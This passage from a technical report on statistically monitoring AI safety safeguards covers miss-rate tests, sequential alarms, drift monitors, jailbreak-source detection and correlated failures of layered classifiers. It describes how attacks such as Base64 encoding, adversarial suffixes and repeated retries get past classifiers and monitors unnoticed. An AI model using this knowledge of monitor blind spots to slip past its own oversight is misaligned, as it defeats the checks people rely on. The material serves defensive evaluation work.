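| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Physically dangerous misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Updates for other threats helped a little, but most of the improvement on a given threat came in one step, when the classifier was updated for that threat. Until then, the failures were quite predictable. The original version let through 57% of harmful gambling requests, so anyone who knew about the first few misses could have forecast more. The updated version let through 1%.

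The failure on role play was mainly false alarms rather than misses. The original version caught 97% of the harmful prompts but blocked 67% of the harmless ones. The paper, which Sangfor employees co-wrote, doesn't report a weekly miss rate for all traffic. The company chose these threats because the classifier handled them badly, so the low starting scores don't show how well it handled everything else.

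How far a new attack raises the overall miss rate depends on how many people use it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a version of Meta's LlamaGuard on 100 harmful prompts, in plain form and under three attacks the model had not seen in training. The model missed 28% of the plain prompts and 50%, 80% and 88% of the disguised ones. The attack with the 88% miss rate encoded the request in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. If a tenth of attackers switched to Base64 and the rest kept using plain prompts, the overall miss rate would rise only from 28% to 34%. Comparing miss rates by type of attack would therefore reveal the problem much sooner than comparing them by date.

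### Updates

The developer knows the date of an update and usually still has the old version. Running both versions on the same stored prompts removes any effect of changing traffic, and McNemar's test then looks only at the prompts on which the two versions differ. Suppose the old version misses 20 of 1,000 harmful prompts and the new one misses 32:

| | New version catches | New version misses |
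|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 966 | 14 |
| Old version misses | 2 | 18 |

If the update made no difference overall, the 16 changed verdicts should split about evenly. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

```
McNemar statistic = (14 − 2)² / (14 + 2) = 9.0
```

The cut-off is 3.84, so the new version is significantly worse. Comparing 20 in 1,000 with 32 in 1,000 as if they came from different prompts would give a statistic of only 2.8.

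Newer versions of a model are often safer, but not always. *JailMeter* (2026) ran 11 published attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell with each newer model. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the rate of harmful compliance on a set of prompts about demographic groups hardly changed between generations of Llama models, staying below 0.12%. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that two kinds of attack succeeded more often on the newer Claude Fable 5.1 (8.19% of attempts) than on Fable 5 (2.72%). The success rate of one of them, which takes only a single persuasive message, rose from 0.42% to 7.63%.

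Stored prompts can also make an update look better than it is. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an evolutionary search to find attacks on each of four generations of Google's Gemma models. The success rate was 19% for Gemma 2, 34% for Gemma 3 and 12% for Gemma 4, though with only three runs per model. Attacks found on one generation worked on another 1.4–7.9% of the time. A developer who tested Gemma 3 only with attacks that had beaten Gemma 2 would have seen a large improvement, even though a new search would have succeeded more often against Gemma 3. The stored set should therefore include plenty of prompts that the old version caught, and developers still need to search for new attacks.

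An update may also change only the false-alarm rate. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including three successive versions of Claude Opus, on 141 prompts about protein design, and measured how well each model's refusals separated risky prompts from harmless ones. Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower on this measure than earlier versions and was no better at refusing the riskiest prompts.

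### Checking every week

The tests so far analyse a finished record once. A developer monitoring a safeguard will want to test every week, and false alarms then accumulate, as they do when testing many features. With 52 separate weekly tests at the 5% level, a safeguard whose miss rate stays as promised has a 93% chance of failing at least one. Retesting the whole record each week causes fewer false alarms because the tests overlap, but the chance of at least one still grows well past 5%.

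Sequential tests avoid this problem, and the simplest way to understand them is as a series of bets. A bettor who doubts the promise starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes it on each harmful case before learning the outcome. If the promised miss rate is 2% and the bettor thinks the true rate is 4%, the bets pay as follows:

```
after a miss:   wealth × 0.04/0.02 = wealth × 2
after a catch:  wealth × 0.96/0.98 = wealth × 0.98
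```

If the promise is accurate, these bets are fair, because the average payout is 0.02 × 0.04/0.02 + 0.98 × 0.96/0.98 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. A tester who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often they look or how long they continue.

The guarantee holds as long as the chance of a miss, given all earlier outcomes, never exceeds 2%, even if misses aren't independent. This condition is conditional coverage with the earlier outcomes as the information set, except that it also allows a lower miss rate. Clustered misses can therefore set off the alarm too, and five in a row are enough starting from a wealth of 1.

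The alarm sounds after roughly 400 harmful cases on average if the true miss rate is 4%, and after roughly 90 if it is 8%. At 2.5%, the bettor's guess is too high and the bettor usually loses money, so the alarm may never sound. Splitting the initial stake between several guesses and adjusting the bets based on earlier cases both help.

In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) use this method to compare two versions of a chatbot. Both versions answer the same prompts, a separate program scores the replies for toxicity, and a small neural network learns from each batch how to bet on the next. They tried it on three openly available models and on copies whose safety training they had partly undone. For one of the models, Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered copies almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed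 fewer prompts for larger changes. When they compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. The test can also ignore changes below a chosen size, which is useful because almost any update alters the replies slightly.

If the miss rate is promised in advance, the bettor has an exact number to bet against. Testing whether misses are more common than last year requires estimating last year's rate first, and an error in that estimate can make an unfair bet look fair. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the same weakness in a test that follows a single reply as the model writes it. That test estimates its betting odds from past replies, so its guarantee holds only with high probability.

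This test is also slower to detect a change that comes late. After 1,000 cases at the promised 2% miss rate, the bettor above would typically have a wealth of about 0.002. If the miss rate then doubled, the alarm would take about 1,200 more cases, compared with 400 if it had doubled at the start. Two other methods react faster to late changes. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, resets the wealth to 1 whenever it falls lower, and the Shiryaev–Roberts method adds a new stake of 1 before every case. Neither keeps the lifetime limit on false alarms, so the tester has to choose a threshold that makes them acceptably rare.

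### Monitoring with few labels

Every method above needs to know which harmful cases got through, and labels are expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a model label most cases and use a few human labels to correct it:

```
estimated error rate = model's figure for the unlabelled cases
                       + (human figure − model's figure) for the labelled cases
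```

Suppose the model's labels give an error rate of 3% on 10,000 cases that people haven't labelled. On another 500 cases, the model's labels give 2.8% and people's labels give 3.6%, a difference of 0.8 percentage points. Adding that difference to the 3% gives an estimate of 3.8%. The model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, although a bad one makes the estimate less precise.

The alarm sounds when the average error rate since launch clearly exceeds the rate before launch by more than a chosen tolerance. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) introduced this rule for fully labelled data so that changes in traffic would not trigger the alarm unless they made the model substantially less accurate.

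Because the rule averages the miss rate since launch, it is slow to detect late changes. Say a safeguard misses 2% of harmful cases for 40 weeks and then 6%, and the tolerance is one percentage point. Even a developer who knew every week's rate exactly would wait 14 weeks for the average to pass 3%. If the rise came after four weeks, the wait would be two weeks. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) instead gives a method that looks for a change at an unknown date, and it detects large rises in the error rate sooner than small ones.

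### Monitoring without labels

A classifier produces scores as it runs, so a developer can at least check whether they have changed. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) stores an early set of scores as a fixed reference and compares it with the most recent 100 or 200 scores. The comparison uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 95% of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 70% of the recent ones are, the statistic is at least 0.25.

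Freezing the reference helps the monitor detect slow decay. If the reference moved with the traffic, each week would look much like the week before, and the monitor might never flag a gradual change.

Recent scores always differ a little from the reference by chance. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the statistic's largest value in each, and took the 97th percentile of those 50 values.

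The main experiment had 800 test cases, covering four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions. In each case the classifier scored 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different collection, most of them harmful. The monitor succeeded if it raised the alarm only after the switch and stayed quiet on a control stream with no switch. It did so in 694 cases, or 86.8%. These are the average delays, in prompts after the switch:

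| Classifier | Paraphrases | Mixed languages | Long wrappers | Public jailbreaks | Adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

Adversarial suffixes are strings of text, found by automated search, that lower a classifier's score when added to a prompt. The search targeted DeBERTa. The suffixes were the slowest change to detect on DeBERTa but among the fastest on the two larger classifiers, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. The detection delay on one classifier is therefore a poor guide to the delay on another.

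The other 106 cases were all false alarms, either before the switch or on the control stream. Every switch was eventually detected, which isn't surprising when the traffic changes from entirely harmless to mostly harmful.

That design is also why an alarm doesn't show that the classifier has become less accurate. A perfect classifier would give the harmless prompts low scores and the harmful ones high scores, so its scores would change as much as possible at the switch even though it made no errors. In real use, a wave of crude attacks could trigger the alarm even if the safeguard caught every one.

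Successful attacks, however, may leave a safeguard's scores looking normal. In a smaller experiment, Leong used only 22 adversarial suffixes that had fooled DeBERTa. DeBERTa gave most of these prompts scores of about 0.01, much like harmless ones, so the monitor on its scores failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs.

False alarms are also a problem. Depending on the classifier, 2% to 9.5% of the 500-prompt control streams raised one. At the lowest rate, a service receiving 50,000 prompts a day could have about two false alarms daily. When Leong mixed in harmless prompts from other sources, such as creative writing and computer code, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on similarly mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

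The monitor also detects only large changes reliably. In simulations of a steady trickle of harmful prompts, the KS monitor reached 80% detection only when those prompts made up at least 20% of traffic. A CUSUM detector reached 80% detection when they made up 4%, after about 930 prompts. But its false alarm rate on mixed traffic was 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and nobody has explained the difference. Even 4% is a lot for a large chatbot, since the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

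An alarm is still a good reason to label some recent prompts. Leong also tried reweighting the calibration data after an alarm, with mixed results.

### Recognising an unfamiliar attack

A developer who already has a collection of attack prompts can look for new sources of attacks, which is more specific than looking for a change in scores. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether recent attacks could have come from any known source, meaning a particular attack method used on a particular chatbot. A switch from one known source to another should not trigger an alarm, because the developer presumably has defenses against both.

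Their detector, Persist-3, reads the chatbot's internal activity as it processes each prompt and measures how far this lies from the typical activity for each known source. It then calculates a p-value for each source by comparing the new prompt with n stored prompts from that source:

```
p-value = (1 + number of stored prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1)
```

If 2 of 99 stored role-play attacks are at least as far from the typical role-play attack as the new prompt is, the p-value for role play is 3/100, or 0.03. The evidence against role play is the negative logarithm of the p-value, −ln 0.03, or about 3.5. For prompts that do come from a source, the evidence against that source averages about 1.

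One odd prompt proves little, so Persist-3 averages the evidence against each source over the last ten prompts and then takes the smallest average. Here are two invented windows with three known sources and an alarm threshold of 2:

| Last ten prompts | Role play | Base64 | Suffixes | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the role-play source | 1.1 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| From a new source | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

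The test uses the smallest average because prompts from one known source rarely resemble those from the others, so a rule that raised the alarm whenever any source failed to fit would reject the first window too. In the second window, even the best-fitting source is implausible. Persist-3 raises the alarm once the best-fitting source has been implausible after three consecutive prompts, which filters out most cases where the average crosses the threshold by chance.

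Persist-3 bases its decision on only the last 12 prompts, so an earlier source soon stops affecting the result. Qian and colleagues compared it with SR-DKW, which uses the Shiryaev–Roberts method to accumulate evidence over the whole stream. They used 11 attack methods on four openly available chatbots, hiding one method at a time and switching to it halfway through a stream of 1,000 attacks. Persist-3 detected the hidden method in 45.8% of streams and SR-DKW in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source.

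The longer memory seems to explain the difference, because SR-DKW's detection rate fell to 37.7% when the researchers limited it to ten prompts. Detection also depended heavily on how much the hidden method differed from the most similar known method, with a correlation of 0.98 across the 11 methods.

The researchers then added each monitor to two existing safeguards. After an alarm, the combined system sent every later prompt in the stream for stricter review. These are the shares of originally successful attacks that each system stopped when the stream switched to a hidden method:

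| Safeguard | Alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

Stopping each additional attack required 13 to 19 extra reviews. The researchers replayed stored prompts and assumed that a review always prevents the harmful reply, so the gains would probably be smaller in practice.

The streams also contained only attacks. Harmless prompts, like attacks from a new source, do not resemble any known attack, so on ordinary traffic Persist-3 would presumably misclassify them as a new source. It therefore needs another system to pick out the attacks first, and it never receives the attacks that this system misses. As with the KS monitor, its false alarm rate is not guaranteed over its lifetime, because the researchers set the threshold on streams of limited length.

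## Testing whether one miss makes the next more likely

One miss can predict another for two reasons. The misses may share a common cause, such as a type of request that is hard for the safeguard and keeps getting through regardless of what happened before. Or there may be true dependence, where the first miss changes what happens next because the attacker repeats the prompt that worked, shares it or builds on the reply.

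Christoffersen's independence test detects clusters of misses whether they come from a fixed set of hard requests or from attackers copying each success, but the two causes call for different responses. If the requests are the cause, the developer can collect them and retrain the safeguard. If attackers are copying successes, how soon the developer finds the first one matters most.

### The retry example

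Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful prompts to a chatbot twice each, in separate conversations. The chatbot's refusals vary at random. Fifty of the prompts (5%) get through 40% of the time and the other 950 never do, so the average miss rate is 2%. These are the expected results:

| First attempt | Second attempt caught | Second attempt missed | Miss rate on second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | 968 | 12 | 1.2% |
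| Missed | 12 | 8 | 40% |

The counts are almost identical to those of the invented safeguard that badly failed the independence test. The first attempt had no effect on the second, but a prompt that got through once gets through again 40% of the time because it is a hard prompt. All 20 prompts that got through the first time are hard, compared with 30 of the 980 that didn't.

True dependence can produce the same table. Imagine an urn with 3 red balls and 147 black ones, where drawing a red ball is a miss. After each draw, the ball goes back along with 95 more of the same color:

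```
first draw red:      3/150             = 2%
red after a red:     (3 + 95)/(150 + 95) = 40%
red after a black:   3/(150 + 95)        = 1.2%
```

In this model, called a Pólya urn, every prompt starts with the same urn, and only the earlier draw changes the odds. The results have exactly the same probabilities as draws from a collection of urns with fixed contents that differ from urn to urn, provided the shares of red balls follow a particular beta distribution. We therefore cannot distinguish the two cases from outcomes alone, however many draws we record.

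Economists have a similar problem with unemployment. People who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again, either because unemployment damages their prospects or because some people were always at higher risk. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the first true state dependence and the second spurious, and also illustrates them with urns. In his urn for true dependence, drawing a red ball adds more red balls, but drawing a black one adds nothing. Unlike with fixed urns, red draws become more common over time, so a long enough record can reveal this kind of dependence.

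In another of Heckman's urn models, the contents change at random, regardless of what the person draws. Earlier draws still help forecast later ones, but less as time passes. A safeguard would behave like this if a faulty update made it weaker for a week.

Heckman's remedy is to follow each person over time and give each one a separate baseline. He used a more elaborate version to study the employment of married women. For women past their childbearing years, having worked before did make them more likely to be working now, but methods that accounted poorly for differences between women greatly exaggerated the effect.

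### Conditioning on difficulty

For a safeguard, the equivalent is to compare attempts at equally difficult prompts. If the tester in the retry example knew which 50 prompts were hard, the pattern would disappear:

| Prompts | Miss rate after a catch | Miss rate after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 1.2% | 40% |
| The 50 hard prompts | 40% | 40% |
| The other 950 | 0% | No misses |

The tester has to estimate each prompt's difficulty, and should use attempts other than the two under test. One way is to send the prompt many more times and estimate its elicitation probability. Another is to count how many other safeguards miss it.

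If the tester's estimate of difficulty is imperfect, some false dependence between misses remains. Suppose the tester recognises only 40 of the 50 hard prompts and puts the other ten with the easy ones. In the group labelled easy, the second attempt would still get through 40% of the time after a miss and about 0.25% of the time after a catch. A tester who trusted the labels would wrongly conclude that one miss causes another.

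Shuffling outcomes within each prompt tests for dependence without measuring difficulty. Suppose a tester sends a prompt ten times and the safeguard misses it four times. If the attempts are independent, all 210 orders of those outcomes are equally likely, and only seven (3%) have all four misses in a row. One prompt is weak evidence, but the tester can count adjacent misses across all the prompts and run a permutation test that shuffles outcomes only within each prompt. A faulty update can still look like true dependence in this test. The test also can't detect dependence like that of the Pólya urn, which makes all orders of the same outcomes equally likely.

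### Retrying real prompts

Real prompts differ widely in difficulty. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four openly available models, 20 times each, at different levels of randomness. Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 72–82% of the prompts got the same label all 20 times.

Some of the variation in the other prompts did not come from random word choice. Even when the models were set to give their most likely reply every time, 5–12% of prompts got more than one label, partly because of small differences in computation and partly because the grader was inconsistent. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. A regression on simple prompt features, such as word length, had an AUROC of 0.73 for predicting which prompts would be unstable.

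How much an attacker gains by retrying depends on these differences. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, about a third of requests would get through within 20 attempts (1 − 0.98²⁰). In the retry example, no more than 5% of requests would get through, however many times the attacker tried.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this idea to forecast what persistent attackers can achieve. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success, that these chances follow a beta distribution, and that attempts at the same request are independent. For large numbers of attempts, this gives

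```
share resisting N attempts ≈ share resisting n attempts × (n/N)^α
```

The exponent α, one of the beta distribution's two parameters, is small when many requests have almost no chance of success. Suppose 60% of requests resist 100 attempts and α is 0.3. Then about 30% should resist 1,000. If all requests had the same chance of success, only 0.6% would resist 1,000 (0.6¹⁰).

Using data from 100 attempts, the forecasting model predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The model has no term for learning from earlier attempts, so differences between requests were enough to explain how the success rate rose with more attempts.

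### Conversations and accounts

A classifier with fixed weights that reads one prompt at a time has no memory of earlier prompts, so one miss can make the next more likely only through the attacker or the rest of the system. In a conversation, the chatbot reads its own earlier replies before writing the next one, and if it has already helped with part of a harmful task, it may be more likely to continue. But attackers who use several turns also get more attempts, and *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that a higher success rate may simply reflect those extra attempts.

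The tester can separate the effect of the history from that of the request by sending the same request again in a new conversation. Here are some invented results for the second harmful request in a conversation:

| First harmful request | Miss rate in the original conversation | Miss rate of the same requests in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 5% | 5% |
| Missed | 30% | 22% |

In the original conversations, the miss rate is 25 percentage points higher after an earlier miss. Seventeen of those points remain when the tester sends the same requests in new conversations, so they come from the requests themselves, perhaps because people who write one effective prompt tend to write another. The history accounts for the other eight points. Some requests, such as "now explain the next step", make no sense in a new conversation, so the tester can instead keep the conversation and replace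 the chatbot's earlier reply with a refusal.

It is harder to tell whether one account's success leads to another's, because attackers can communicate elsewhere. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that influence between people generally can't be separated from the tendency of similar people to form ties without strong assumptions. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both have been injured, and whose weight changes for the same reason. An observer who didn't know about the injuries might think one student's weight had influenced the other's. Friends also tend to share surroundings, which can affect them both.

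Two accounts that get past a safeguard within an hour of each other may belong to people who exchanged a prompt, have similar skills or read the same forum post. If both used the same unusual wording, similar skills are an unlikely explanation, but both could still have copied it from the forum. The developer may have little need to know which happened, because blocking close copies of the first prompt would stop the second either way.

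### When one layer's miss forecasts the next

Many AI systems use several safeguards, often called layers, so that one can catch what another misses. A tester can check whether a miss by the first layer predicts a miss by the next on the same request.

The usual argument for layering safeguards assumes that one safeguard's miss doesn't make the next one's more likely. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

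For two layers that see the same input and have miss rates p1 and p2, the joint miss rate is

```
P(both miss) = p1 × p2 + φ × √(p1 × (1 − p1) × p2 × (1 − p2))
```

where φ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose both layers miss 5% of harmful requests and the correlation is 0.4:

```
P(both miss) = 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0025 + 0.019 = 0.0215
```

Together, the two layers miss 2.15% of harmful requests, almost nine times the 0.25% that a developer would get by multiplying their miss rates. A request that gets past the first layer has a 43% chance of getting past the second, so the second layer is still useful, but it stops far fewer of these requests than the developer would expect.

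Hard requests could explain all of this. If 11.6% of requests were hard, and each layer independently missed 43% of those and none of the others, the layers would have these individual and joint miss rates.

Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions of each. *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software* models how the versions can fail together even though the teams work independently. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends this model and shows that the versions are less likely to fail together if the teams use different methods.

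### Seven safeguards around one chatbot

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included a safety classifier, two detectors that read the chatbot's internal activity, and a filter for improbable text. The main experiments used Vicuna-7B, an old chatbot with weak safety training, because correlations between misses can't be measured when there are hardly any misses. An automated attack used knowledge of which safeguard was in place to search for prompts that would get past it.

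They distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Shared weak requests:** whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker tailors a prompt to each one.
- **Shared misses:** whether the same prompt gets past both. The joint-miss formula applies to this quantity.
- **Misses of the whole stack:** how often an attacker who targets all the layers together succeeds.

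For shared weak requests, the correlations between the six safeguards other than the classifier ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. When the researchers ran the attack repeatedly on the chatbot with no safeguard, the results of any two runs had an average correlation of 0.620, based on three estimates ranging from 0.564 to 0.658. The correlations between safeguards don't by themselves show common blind spots, because repeating the same attack could produce correlations as high as any of them.

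They then measured each request's difficulty by how often it succeeded against the unprotected chatbot, and conditioned on that. A partial correlation does this by removing the part of a correlation that both safeguards owe to difficulty:

```
partial correlation = (φ − r1 × r2) / √((1 − r1²) × (1 − r2²))
```

Here r1 and r2 are the correlations of the two safeguards' misses with difficulty. The average correlation between the six safeguards' misses fell from 0.585 to 0.171 after controlling for difficulty, so difficulty explained 71% of it. A correlation of about 0.71 between each safeguard's misses and difficulty would produce that drop, because 0.71² ≈ 0.5 and (0.585 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.17.

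The 71% figure varies with the statistical model and the chatbot. Under a different statistical model of the same data, difficulty accounts for 83%. On Llama 2, a chatbot with stronger safety training, the figure was 34%. However, the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests to Llama 2, and the correlation between runs without a safeguard ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, too widely for a useful comparison.

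To measure shared misses, the researchers gave all the safeguards the same 800 attack prompts. Two safeguards had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked any prompts. Another two blocked no more than 30. All four did almost nothing, but a tester who looked only at the correlations might conclude that they shared blind spots. Running the unprotected chatbot on the same prompts makes their lack of effect obvious.

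An attack on the whole stack succeeded more often than the separate tests suggested. The classifier was by far the strongest layer, letting through 3% of attacks, while the unprotected chatbot let through 74%. Without the classifier, the other six layers together let through 57.3%. The separate tests would have predicted 47.3%, the share of requests that got past all six layers when each was tested alone. The strongest of the six let through 64.7% by itself, so adding the other five reduced the miss rate by only 7.4 points.

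Layers also interact on harmless prompts. The full stack refused 83% of them, although at least one layer alone had refused only 60%.

Even the classifier's strength depended on the attack. The first attack got 3% of requests past it. A second, in which a language model rewrote the requests, got 19% past it with a thirtieth as many prompts, so a developer who had tested only the first attack would have underestimated the failure rate.

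### Rules and judges for agent actions

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang studied five safeguards that check the actions of AI agents, such as commands to delete a database. One is a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The other four are language models that judge the action. All five checked the same 1,119 actions, 560 of which they should have blocked.

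The rules and one of the judges missed about as many actions together as multiplication predicts, while two judges missed far more:

| Layers | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang calculates how many independent layers would give the same joint miss rate:

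```
equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)
```

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two layers is √(p1 × p2). Two independent layers score 2. The two invented layers with a correlation of 0.4 score ln 0.0215 / ln 0.05, or 1.28. Perfectly correlated layers with equal miss rates score 1. If the rates differ, the minimum score is above 1, so the score can make an uneven pair look better than it is.

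Some verdicts refer an action to a person. The rules plus one judge are equivalent to more layers than any two judges, whether a referral counts as a miss or a catch. If it counts as a miss, the rules plus one judge are equivalent to 1.86–2.09 layers and two judges to 1.22–1.44. If it counts as a catch, the ranges are 1.80–2.13 and 1.21–1.57.

Other conclusions did change when referrals to a person were counted as misses instead of catches. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, so its miss rate rose from 1.4% to 9.8%. Its correlations with the other judges also rose, from 0.15–0.25 to at least 0.33. Adding it to the other three judges appeared to catch 21 more actions, but eight of those were referrals, which add no protection if nobody reviews them or the reviewer approves them without much thought.

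A layer's own miss rate poorly predicted how much it would add. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's misses by 20%, but they caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

The case for combining rules with judges is weaker than the main figures suggest. The developers had tuned the rules on one of the three sets of actions and patched them after seeing failures on another. On the third set, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions. In a further test on commands collected by a different team, every layer missed most cases, and the misses of paired rules and judges were only about halfway between perfectly correlated and independent. Yang found no correlation in the main data but could not establish statistically that the rules and judges were independent, and a moderate correlation could have gone undetected.

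### Why neither study identifies the mechanism

The two studies' results differ partly because they measure different things. Yang correlates safeguards' verdicts on the same fixed actions, with no attacker adapting to the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed compare requests after an attacker has searched for a separate way past each safeguard, so an easy request tends to get past all of them. Most of their safeguards also depend on the same chatbot, while Yang's rules use no language model.

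Both studies contain pairs with correlations close to zero, but for different reasons. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, these pairs all include the classifier, which missed so little that its misses could hardly correlate with those of any other layer. The classifier's miss rate was about 3% and the text filter's about 72%, which limits their correlation to about 0.11. The measured correlation was 0.110, so its low value doesn't show that the two layers had different blind spots. Yang's rules and judges had more similar miss rates, and their correlations were still near zero after adjustment for the maximum possible.

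For the pairs that do fail together, shared difficulty is clearly part of the explanation, but neither study shows how large a part. Yang measured an action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which layers the measure included and how it counted referrals. The rest might come from similar training, or a better measure of difficulty might explain it, as in the retry example with ten mislabelled prompts.

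Yang tested whether disguising commands causes two judges to miss them at once. Disguised commands were less likely than others to get past both judges, although the narrower of the two tests relied on at most three cases where both judges missed the command.

Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected the safeguards to fail together because they all depend on the same chatbot. If so, they argue, the correlation that difficulty doesn't explain should be lower around a chatbot with stronger safety training. It was 0.187 for Llama 2, which has the stronger training, and 0.171 for Vicuna, which doesn't support their explanation. But the comparison is rough, because the researchers had to retrain the two internal detectors for Llama 2 and the attack rarely succeeded against it. Using the same benchmark and grader for all the safeguards could also have made their misses look more alike than they were.

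## Setting a threshold with a conformal guarantee

The tests so far are used to look for evidence against a promised miss rate, but a developer first has to decide what to promise, and conformal methods offer a way to do this. The developer sets aside some labelled attacks as a calibration set and uses their scores to choose a threshold that will, on average, let through at most a stated share of new attacks. This doesn't require a model of how the scores are distributed. It only requires that the new attacks are exchangeable with the calibration attacks, meaning that every ordering of the combined attacks is equally likely.

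### Where the guarantee comes from

Suppose a classifier has scored 99 calibration attacks when a new attack arrives. If the 100 attacks are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new attack's score is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest, so each rank has a probability of 1%.

The developer now puts the threshold at the fifth-lowest calibration score and blocks everything that scores at least that high. The new attack gets through only if it ranks among the lowest five of the 100, and the chance of that is 5%. (Tied scores can only lower it.)

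This threshold catches 95 of the 99 calibration attacks, which is 96% rather than 95%, because the calculation has to leave room for the new attack. In general, with n calibration attacks and a promised miss rate of α, the safeguard must catch at least this many of them:

```
(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up
```

A set of 99 calibration attacks is too small to support a promise to catch 99.9% of attacks. The formula gives 99.9, which rounds up to 100. That is more than the 99 attacks available, so the developer could keep the promise only by blocking everything. The lowest miss rate that n attacks can support is 1/(n + 1), so a 99.9% promise requires at least 999 calibration attacks. With exactly 999, the safeguard has to catch every one.

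This method is called split conformal prediction because the developer splits the calibration data from the classifier's training data. Without the split, the classifier would probably give the calibration attacks higher scores than new ones, so the ranks would no longer be equally likely. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calls the basic guarantee "almost obvious".

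In its general form, the method gives each case a set of plausible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true label. Calibrating on attacks alone makes the guarantee apply specifically to attacks. This matters because harmful requests are rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a safeguard that labels every request harmless is right 99.9% of the time but misses every attack.

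### How much the real miss rate varies

The 5% is an average over calibration sets as well as over attacks. A developer calibrates once, and the 99 attacks in that particular set may happen to be unusually easy or hard to catch. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the exact distribution of the resulting rate when attacks are independent and scores never tie. For a promised miss rate of 5%, it works out as follows:

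| Calibration attacks | Average miss rate | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5% | 2.0–9.0% |
| 999 | 5% | 3.9–6.2% |
| 9,999 | 5% | 4.6–5.4% |

With 99 attacks in the calibration set, there is a 44% chance that the real miss rate is above 5%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the guarantee fixes only the average miss rate across possible calibration sets, while the tail of the distribution determines how often a developer ends up with a bad set. The 2021 guide suggests about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes.

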